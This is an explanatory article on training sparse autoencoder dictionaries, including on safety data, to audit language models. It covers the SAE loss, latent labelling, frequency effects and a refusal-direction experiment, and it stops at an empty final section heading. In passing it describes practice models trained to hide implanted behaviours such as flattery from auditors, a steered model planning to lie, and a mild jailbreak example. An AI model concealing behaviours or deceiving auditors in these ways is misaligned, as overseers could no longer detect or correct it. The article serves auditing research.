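# Training Sparse Dictionaries on Safety-Relevant Data to Audit Language Models

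## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does an auditor want from it?

A sparse dictionary is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many units. Researchers hope each unit will stand for one recognisable concept. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Some researchers use them in alignment audits, which look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model.

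An SAE learns its units from text, so the choice of text affects which concepts an auditor can see. A general dictionary learns from broad web text or ordinary chat. A targeted dictionary learns at least partly from text chosen for its relevance to a safety concern, such as harmful requests or the training data of a model under suspicion.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next. These lists contain a lot of information about the model's computations, but a human reader sees only raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

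One way to study a model's internals is to look at single neurons, the hidden units inside a layer, and ask what makes each one fire. Early researchers found some neurons that matched a clear concept and many that did not. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the most famous of the confusing neurons was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

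The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so five directions must overlap, and reading one picks up a little of the others. The network could still store more than two features when each was absent from most inputs, because overlapping features rarely appeared together and the interference caused little error. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so it can fit a very large number of almost perpendicular directions. If concepts are such directions, and only a few are present at any token, a method that looks for a few active directions among many candidates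 might recover them.

Several researchers have recently disputed this picture. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image models and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a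 smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

This matters to an auditor because neurons come with the model, so nobody has to choose text to train them on. Dictionaries can still be useful, but they are one of several ways to divide up a model's activations, and their dependence on training text is a drawback that some of the others avoid.

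### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes in the activation vector $x$ at one token and gives each unit of the dictionary a strength, which is usually zero. These units are called latents here; many papers call them features. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the latents' directions in proportion to their strengths. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of latent $i$ is

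$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $c$ is a learned constant vector and $m$ is the number of latents. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the tokens of the dictionary's training text:

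$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule by which the encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Training then only has to reduce the reconstruction error. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every strength toward zero, which TopK avoids.

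A toy example shows the trade. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and that on one token of a request for a soup recipe the activation is $x = (2,\ 1.88,\ 2.34)$. The dictionary has six latents. Latent A has the direction $(1, 0, 0)$ and fires on text about cooking. Latent B has the direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and fires on requests for instructions. The encoder gives A a strength of 2 and B a strength of 3, and the decoder (with $c$ at zero) adds them up:

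$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 3\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (2,\ 1.8,\ 2.4).$$

The squared error is $0.08^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.01$. Latent C, with the direction $(0,\ 0.8,\ {-0.6})$, could remove that error by firing at a strength of 0.1. But if $\lambda$ is 0.2, C would add 0.02 to the penalty and reduce the error by only 0.01, so the loss is lower when C is inactive. TopK with $k = 2$ would drop C as well. If C stood for sarcasm, an auditor reading the output would see cooking and instructions but miss the trace of sarcasm in $x$.

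Researchers describe a dictionary with a few numbers. Its width is the number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which would be 2 for the token above. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A latent is dead if it has stopped firing, which usually means it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance, but the share of dead latents rose with width, from about 2% to 35% and then 65%, so the largest had only about 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and 7% of the latents were dead at the end. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder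 and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

Good scores on these measures do not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could rebuild every activation perfectly and reveal no structure. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with their own dictionary's reconstructions, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The reconstructions evidently left out much of what GPT-4 uses, and the scores do not show whether the missing part would matter to an auditor.

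### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label the latents. Researchers label each one afterwards, normally by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. A person or a second language model then reads these top-activating examples and writes a short description. The passages often come from the dictionary's own training text, so that text can shape the label as well as the latent.

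Templeton and colleagues then checked some labels in two ways. The first measured specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. They had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations of a latent from 0, if the label was unrelated to the passage, to 3, if it cleanly fitted the highlighted text. Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. Sensitivity matters at least as much to an auditor, because a latent whose label fits every time it fires can still miss most instances of the concept.

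Their other check was steering, which means artificially raising or lowering a latent's strength while the model runs and watching the model's output. When they held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a latent for secrecy made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

A label is still a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues recall a case in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automatic scoring method gave high marks to the explanation that it fired on every "stop". That explanation also covered a great many cases where the unit didn't fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) rank labels based on selected examples as weakly supported. Support is stronger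 when the label predicts where the latent will fire in unseen text, and stronger still when the test includes near misses chosen to make its predictions fail.

Safety labels need this care more than most. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "treacherous turns", which may suggest an AI system waiting for a chance to betray people, but the sample passages that Templeton and colleagues print for it describe a company that changes its terms after an acquisition and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise. Steering does not settle what a latent represents either, because an edit can change a model's answer through a route that the model was not using before, as in an experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. A latent for lying also does not show that a model lies, since any model trained on novels will represent lies.

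### What an auditor does with a dictionary

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 practice models for auditors to investigate. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and has been trained not to admit it when asked. Ordinary testing may fail on such a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a deceptive model. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

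An auditor might want a dictionary for three jobs. The most ambitious is to search for behaviour nobody has thought of. The auditor runs the model on varied prompts, looks at which latents fire and investigates anything that seems out of place. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs work best for this kind of search, because nobody has to supply the concepts beforehand.

An auditor may instead suspect something specific, such as that a model flatters its users. The auditor then looks for a latent for flattery, checks whether it fires when the model answers, and steers it to see whether the behaviour changes. A serious alternative here is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property from the activations. *Position* concedes that SAEs may do worse than other methods on concepts known in advance. Templeton and colleagues found that probes built from only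 a handful of examples were harder to interpret than latents and mostly failed at steering, but did not claim that this would hold with more data.

The last job is monitoring. A latent that fires on harmful requests could flag them as they arrive. It would need high sensitivity, including to phrasings that nobody foresaw. Probes are an alternative for this job too.

In AuditBench, latents from existing dictionaries gave an AI investigator little help with open-ended search on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues showed the investigator the 50 strongest latents from dictionaries made by Goodfire at each token of 50 generic prompts, after filtering out positions where the latents had no common theme. The best tool generated many varied openings for the suspect model to complete, without using the model's internals, and raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. The study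 tested only one way of presenting latents to one fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the investigator often failed to use good evidence from other tools too. Still, the quality of the dictionary may not have been what limited the investigator, in which case a better dictionary might not help much with auditing.

### Four kinds of safety-relevant data

The data that researchers use for targeted dictionaries falls into four broad kinds.

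- Harmful requests ask a model for help with something it should refuse. A mild example is a user who wants a fake letter from the council to scare a neighbour out of a parking space.
- Jailbreak attempts try to get around a refusal. The same user might ask for a scene in a play in which a character with no rules reads the letter aloud, in full.
- Deceptive dialogues contain statements that the speaker has reason to know are false. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, which is impossible for a model of this type while the word is still in the conversation. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When they raised it, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget.
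- Suspect fine-tuning data is the text that someone used to give a particular model its later training. For one set of AuditBench models it consisted of 3,000 conversations that displayed the implanted behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. With flattery as the behaviour, half the file might show an assistant praising every poem it receives, and the other half might be help with spreadsheets.

Harmful requests, jailbreaks and deceptive dialogues reflect what auditors worry about in models generally. Fine-tuning data is specific to one model, and the auditor may not know what, if anything, is wrong with that model.

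### The limits of a partial list

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, described an ambitious dream of "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Nobody has such a list, and Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of one, even for a single layer of a single model. Feature coverage, the share of a model's concepts with their own latent, is therefore always partial. A concept without its own latent may be spread over several others or lost in the reconstruction error, and an auditor who reads the labels will not find it.

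Concepts that are rare in a dictionary's training text are the most likely to be missing from the dictionary, which is the main argument for adding safety data. But whoever picks that data has already decided what is worth looking for. A targeted dictionary might reveal concepts that an audit would otherwise have missed, or it might mostly reflect what the auditors already expected to find.

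## Why do dictionaries trained on ordinary text miss safety concepts?

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them where they reduce the loss most. A latent for a concept that rarely appears in the training text reduces the loss only slightly, even if the language model represents that concept clearly. Many concepts that matter for safety are rare. Web text contains a lot about crime and violence, but few requests for help with a crime, and even fewer that an AI assistant refuses.

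### The frequency argument

Suppose that a concept $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of the tokens in the dictionary's training text. Without a latent for it, the dictionary makes some extra error at each occurrence. A latent of its own removes that error but adds a little to the sparsity penalty. If $g_i$ is the net saving at each occurrence, the latent lowers the average loss by

$$p_i \times g_i.$$

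A dictionary with room for $N$ latents reaches the lowest loss by keeping the $N$ concepts for which this product is largest.

Suppose a latent for football scores would save 0.4 on one token in 5,000, an average of 0.00008 per token. A latent for requests to forge an official letter might save 2 at each occurrence, but if such requests turn up on only one token in 2 million, its average is 0.000001. The football latent saves eighty times as much overall, so a dictionary that is short of space will keep it and drop the forgery latent. Adding enough text to bring forgery requests up to one token in 10,000 would raise the forgery latent's average to 0.0002, which is higher than the football latent's.

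*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple version of this argument. In its model, each occurrence of a concept adds a loss of 1 if the concept has no latent and a smaller loss $\lambda$ if it has one. Giving a latent to concept $i$, which occurs with probability $p_i$, therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. Since only $p_i$ differs between concepts, the $N$ latents go to the $N$ most common concepts, and a wider dictionary adds new ones in order of decreasing frequency. The model assumes that each latent serves a single concept and that the concepts' directions are all at right angles. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true of real dictionaries.

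Rarity also makes a latent harder to learn, because a concept that appears only a few times gives the dictionary few examples to learn from. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial activations with known features, describes very rare features as difficult to learn and very frequent ones as dominating the reconstruction loss. Part of the problem is the training method. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested a new method called BeFOND on known features, split into five groups by frequency. BeFOND recovered more features than existing methods in every group, including the rarest. Better training on the same text may therefore capture some concepts that today's dictionaries miss.

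### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence for the argument in a large model comes from three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), estimated how often each name occurred in the training text, and checked which concepts had a latent. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not.

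The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was similar in all four categories and changed with the size of the dictionary. This cut-off was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, it was just under one occurrence per 12 million tokens.

Claude had clearly learned about many of the concepts that had no latent. It could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

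The frequencies are rough because they come from a search for each name, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb. A bigger problem is that the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's own, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. Claude may represent rare concepts more faintly or less distinctly, which would make them hard for a dictionary to find in any text. Templeton and colleagues point out that their data cannot separate this explanation from rarity in the dictionary's training text. The difference matters for targeted dictionaries because adding safety data helps only if the dictionary's text is at least part of the cause. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the model fixed and changing the dictionary's text.

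### Missing, scattered and merged concepts

A general dictionary can fail on a concept in three ways, and each causes an auditor a different kind of trouble.

The dictionary may have no latent for the concept at all. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds had purple underparts. The SAE never learned a latent for purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed them. An auditor who finds no latent for a concept may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it.

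The concept may instead be split across several latents. Templeton and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a dictionary that has no latent for New York City but has one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. Together, the two identify the city. An auditor could spot a combination of two latents but would be unlikely to spot a combination of thirty.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports a similar result for refusals, from a study of what a small model does with a question it cannot answer. In a general dictionary with 32,768 latents, the direction for refusing to answer split into one latent for the usual opening words of a refusal and others for apologies, official-sounding language and hedging. An auditor could not tell from the labels on those other latents that the model was about to refuse.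 The model refused because it did not know the answer, so these refusals may differ from refusals of harmful requests.

Finally, the dictionary may merge the concept into a broader one. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent contributed more than any other to Claude's output of the word "cannot". It evidently matters to refusals, but it also fires on text that merely describes harm, so a monitor based on it would flag news reports and crime novels along with harmful requests. The training text for these dictionaries also contained no conversations in the format that people use with Claude, and several latents that responded to such conversations appear, from their top examples, to represent dialogue in general, including interviews and film scripts.

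### A test with the refusal direction

In 2024, four interpretability researchers made a comparison that was not possible in the Claude experiment. They trained two SAEs on the same small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same training settings but different text. They used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, for one SAE and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and various chatbots, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens of activations from the middle of the model. The researchers put the Pile passages into the model's chat format so that the format would not explain a difference between the SAEs.

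By the usual measures, each dictionary did better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LMSYS chat | LMSYS chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |

On chat, the Pile dictionary used more latents per token and still explained about six percentage points less of the variance. The gap is modest, but these scores are averages over all kinds of tokens, so an auditor can learn little from them about whether the dictionary captures any single concept well enough.

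The team therefore tested one concept, refusal, directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had shown that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses, based on tests of 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this refusal direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones too.

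The refusal direction $r$ is a difference between two averages. The team used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and took the model's activation $x$ at the last token of each:

$$r = \overline{x}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{x}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They then computed the same difference from a dictionary's reconstructions. The constant $c$ in the decoder is the same for every input, so it cancels, which leaves

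$$\hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\overline{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \overline{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i.$$

The bracket shows how much more strongly latent $i$ fires on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. If a dictionary has captured refusal well, $\hat{r}$ points in nearly the same direction as $r$, and a few latents account for most of the sum.

The chat dictionary did much better on both measures. Its $\hat{r}$ was closer to the true direction. To measure how many latents each dictionary needed, the team took the $k$ latents with the largest differences, adjusted their weights to fit $r$ as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to fit $r$ better than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

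The most important latents in the two dictionaries also differed. In the chat dictionary, the top latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The second did the same, often for requests with sexual content, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests. In the Pile dictionary, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which fired at the end of harmless instructions, was obviously connected to refusal. The researchers describe these interpretations as shallow.

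The Pile dictionary spread refusal over dozens of latents. The single Pile latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent any mention of harm, often firing on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it did not separate harmful requests from harmful subjects in general. In a steering test, removing the direction of the best chat latent was also more effective at stopping refusals than removing the direction of the best Pile latent.

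The researchers themselves attribute the missing concepts to frequency. Harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than other text about harm, so representing them would be a poor use of one of the dictionary's 32,768 latents. If the cut-off from Claude 3 Sonnet applied here, a concept would need to occur about once in 33,000 tokens, or about 12,000 times in the 400 million training tokens, to have an even chance of getting a latent.

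The experiment also helps answer the question that Templeton and colleagues had to leave open. Both dictionaries used the same model, so a faint representation of refusal in the model cannot explain why only one dictionary captured it.

### Does the text matter more than the model?

Models may learn refusal during chat training, so a dictionary might mainly need activations from a chat model to capture it. To test this, the team trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, which has had no chat training, using the same two sets of text and the same settings. This gave four combinations of model and data.

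The dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model with Pile data, and it had a single latent closer to that direction. It did so even though the direction came from the chat model and this dictionary was not trained on that model's activations. For this concept, the text mattered more than the version of the model. The result probably depends on the base model already having some representation of harmful requests, so it would not carry over to an entirely new behaviour created by later training.

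A further test suggests that the training data does not need to include refusals either. The researchers trained another SAE on only the users' messages in the LMSYS conversations, about 100 million tokens. It also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did, with a quarter as much training data.

These results come from one small model, one type of SAE and one layer. The team first noticed the problem in a general dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model, where refusal was also spread over many latents, but they did not train a chat dictionary for that model. They also trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, as *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports, so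 chance could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it usually is. Chance is less likely to explain the whole result, because the base-model dictionary trained on chat also beat the Pile dictionary.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, which share a core of latents but also have latents of their own. Kazei compared three candidate directions for refusing when the model doesn't know the answer. They were between 50 and 81 degrees apart, but pushing the model along any of them made it begin most of its wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings led to an actual refusal. A dictionary could therefore miss the direction that Arditi and colleagues measured and still contain something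 that affects refusal, so closeness to that direction is a useful but incomplete test of whether a dictionary has captured refusal.

The data was also ordinary chat. LMSYS-Chat-1M includes some harmful requests, but nobody selected the conversations for harm, so the experiment does not show what a dictionary would gain from a purely harmful dataset. It does show that better-matched text gives a cleaner latent for a concept the researchers had chosen in advance, but that is easier than finding an unknown concept.

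### The cost of a wider dictionary

The frequency argument also suggests adding latents until even rare concepts are worth including. This remedy needs no safety data, so it can be applied without deciding in advance what to look for.

Dictionaries need more latents to capture rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that capturing a concept found once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents, roughly 83 times the 12 million in their largest dictionary. If learning each concept takes a certain number of examples, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. The computing power needed for training is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of text, so it would rise by a factor of about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take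 far more computing power than training the model did.

Even much smaller dictionaries take a lot of computing power and storage when researchers want them for a whole model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 30 million latents in total, or some 75,000 each on average. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the project used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also reports storing about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

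A wider dictionary may also use its extra latents on concepts that a smaller one already covers. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The extra width also added latents for new concepts, including a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. But splitting one latent into several can scatter a merged concept across them, and it gives the auditor more labels to read.

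Michaud and colleagues show how this problem could become severe. Some concepts may have several dimensions, such as colour, whose hues form a circle. A dictionary can cover the circle with a few latents or with dozens that each cover a smaller arc, and each added latent lowers the loss a little. If the concept is common enough, adding another latent for it can lower the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare concept.

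In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that a dictionary of width $N$ discovers grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which are within the range of their rough estimates, a dictionary ten times as wide would find only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where one very common concept could absorb latents in this way, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

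The problem may be less severe in real dictionaries. When Michaud and colleagues let an artificial concept vary in strength as well as position, a setup they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They leave open which case applies to language models.

Some concepts may also be missing from even the widest dictionary that is practical to train. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah notes that the largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. He guesses that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which implies at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. He thinks the rarest features may be effectively impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency.

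Choosing different training text raises a concept's frequency without changing the dictionary's width. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried this with an SAE of only 16,384 latents. They trained one copy further on physics-related passages from a web collection and another on the whole collection. The first copy's latents covered more of the rare words in physics papers. They found a similar pattern for toxic text.

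With a dictionary of fixed width, an auditor who switches to targeted text gains detail in that area but loses some everywhere else, including where an unexpected problem might be. For Qwen, the chat dictionary explained 74.2% of the variance on the Pile, compared with 80.8% for the dictionary trained on the Pile.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) combines the two remedies, width and chat data. Its SAEs have up to a million latents and were trained first on text like that used to train Google's Gemma 3 models, then on the chat versions' own replies to real users' prompts, some from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The paper still lists as an open problem how much such dictionaries miss and how much that matters in practice. The Qwen experiment doesn't show how much width could help without chat data, because the team never trained a wider dictionary on the Pile. They suggested repeating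 their tests on the public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, which were trained on general text and come in several widths, up to about a million latents.

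## How is a dictionary trained on safety data?

Researchers can include safety data from the start of a dictionary's training, add it later, or keep an existing dictionary unchanged and train a second one to work alongside it. These methods use nearly the same loss function but differ in the training text, the starting weights, or the vector that the dictionary has to reconstruct. Most comparisons use harmless topics such as medicine, chemistry or United Nations debates, so the results may not fully apply to safety data.

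### Training on safety data alone

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss on the activation $x$ at one token. A dictionary that learns only from safety text $S$ minimises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[\ell(x)].$$

A dictionary trained only on text from one domain doesn't use latents for unrelated topics such as football scores. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two of Google's Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on far more text. Their latents were also more specific. One fired on infectious mononucleosis, while the latents that a Gemma Scope dictionary used on medical text included some for the words "often" and "get".

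Part of the gain may have come from uniform formatting. O'Neill and colleagues gave every example the same format so that the dictionary would not use latents to represent the structure of the text, whereas Gemma Scope's training text was far more varied.

A dictionary trained only on safety data is unreliable outside that domain. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested dictionaries for GPT-2 small on words with several meanings and found a related trade-off. Dictionaries trained on the same kind of text as the test had higher precision, while those trained on general text had higher recall. If the same holds for safety concepts, a dictionary trained only on safety data would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases than one trained on general text.

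### Oversampling

Oversampling keeps the general text $G$ and gives safety text a share $a$ of the training tokens. The dictionary then minimises

$$(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}[\ell(x)] + a\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}[\ell(x)].$$

Anthropic tried this after finding that even its dictionary with 34 million latents had few that were specific to bioweapons.

If a concept occurs on a share $p_G$ of general tokens and $p_S$ of safety tokens, its frequency in the mix is

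$$p = (1-a)\,p_G + a\,p_S.$$

As an illustration, suppose that requests for a fake doctor's note account for one general token in 10 million and one safety token in 100. In 500 million tokens of general text, the concept occurs about 50 times. With $a = 0.5\%$, its frequency becomes

$$0.995 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} + 0.005 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

so 500 million tokens of the mix contain about 25,000 occurrences. A concept found only in the general text loses just 0.5% of its occurrences.

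The required share of safety data depends on how common the concept is within that data. If the cut-off from Claude 3 Sonnet applied to a dictionary with 131,072 working latents, a concept would need to occur about once in 131,000 training tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. Requests for a fake doctor's note would reach that frequency with a safety share of 0.08%. A narrower concept, found once in 100,000 safety tokens, would need a share of about 76%.

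When data from one domain makes up most of the training mix, everything else becomes rarer. In one experiment in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used a mix with 90% biology data. At that share, a concept found only in the general text is ten times rarer than it would be in general text alone.

The formula also counts repeats as if they were new examples. If safety text makes up 0.5% of 500 million tokens, that is 2.5 million tokens. An auditor who has only 250,000 tokens of safety text must use each one ten times, so the 25,000 occurrences include only 2,500 different ones.

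### Fine-tuning an existing dictionary

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a general dictionary and continues training on safety text or a mix that includes it. This can take far less training than starting from scratch. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* describes a dictionary for the base version of Mistral-7B that was fine-tuned on only 5 million chat activations. It came close, in sparsity and reconstruction, to a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend fine-tuning by default, since the other methods they tried did about as well. An auditor can also fine-tune in stages, for example on ordinary chat first and then on a suspect model's training data.

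The main risk is that the dictionary loses general concepts. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, fine-tuned a general dictionary on a billion tokens of chemistry text. The variance it explained rose from 57.1% to 83.7% on chemistry text but fell from 71.9% to 44.8% on general text, where the number of latents used per token also rose from 50 to 95. Including general text in the training data seems to prevent this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained on equal parts safety and general text and found no decline on general text.

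Even then, the old labels may no longer fit. In the dictionary that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, the cosine similarity between a latent's old and new directions averaged 0.73, or an angle of about 43 degrees. They warn that a latent's meaning may change, and they generated new labels for the whole dictionary.

Fine-tuning on the average loss still favours the most common concepts within the safety text. To give rare ones more weight, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average over a batch of $N$ examples with a "tilted" loss:

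$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,\ell(x_i)}\right).$$

When $t$ is close to zero, the tilted loss is approximately the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token with a rare concept has a loss of 5. The average is 1.04, but the tilted loss is about 2.7 at $t = 2$ and 4.5 at $t = 10$, so reducing the rare token's loss lowers the tilted loss much more than it lowers the average.

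On physics text, a larger $t$ led to latents for more of the rare words. In a test on a very small model, a larger $t$ also slightly raised the average error. The tilted loss takes more computation. It also favours latents that fire more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues consider good for detection but worse for fine control. The token with the largest loss might be garbled text instead of a rare concept, so the method probably needs clean data.

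### Re-initialising some latents

The latents of a general dictionary may all be in use already, which could make it hard for fine-tuning to repurpose any of them for a new concept. Smith and colleagues tested this by resetting a random share of the latents before fine-tuning on chat data. They did not change the training objective.

The resets did not clearly change how well the dictionary detected harmful requests, and they could make its latents harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that the new latents had too little training, because fine-tuning was short compared with the original run. Resetting latents at random also destroys some that work. Resetting only dead latents, which are common in wide dictionaries, would avoid this.

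### Adding a second dictionary

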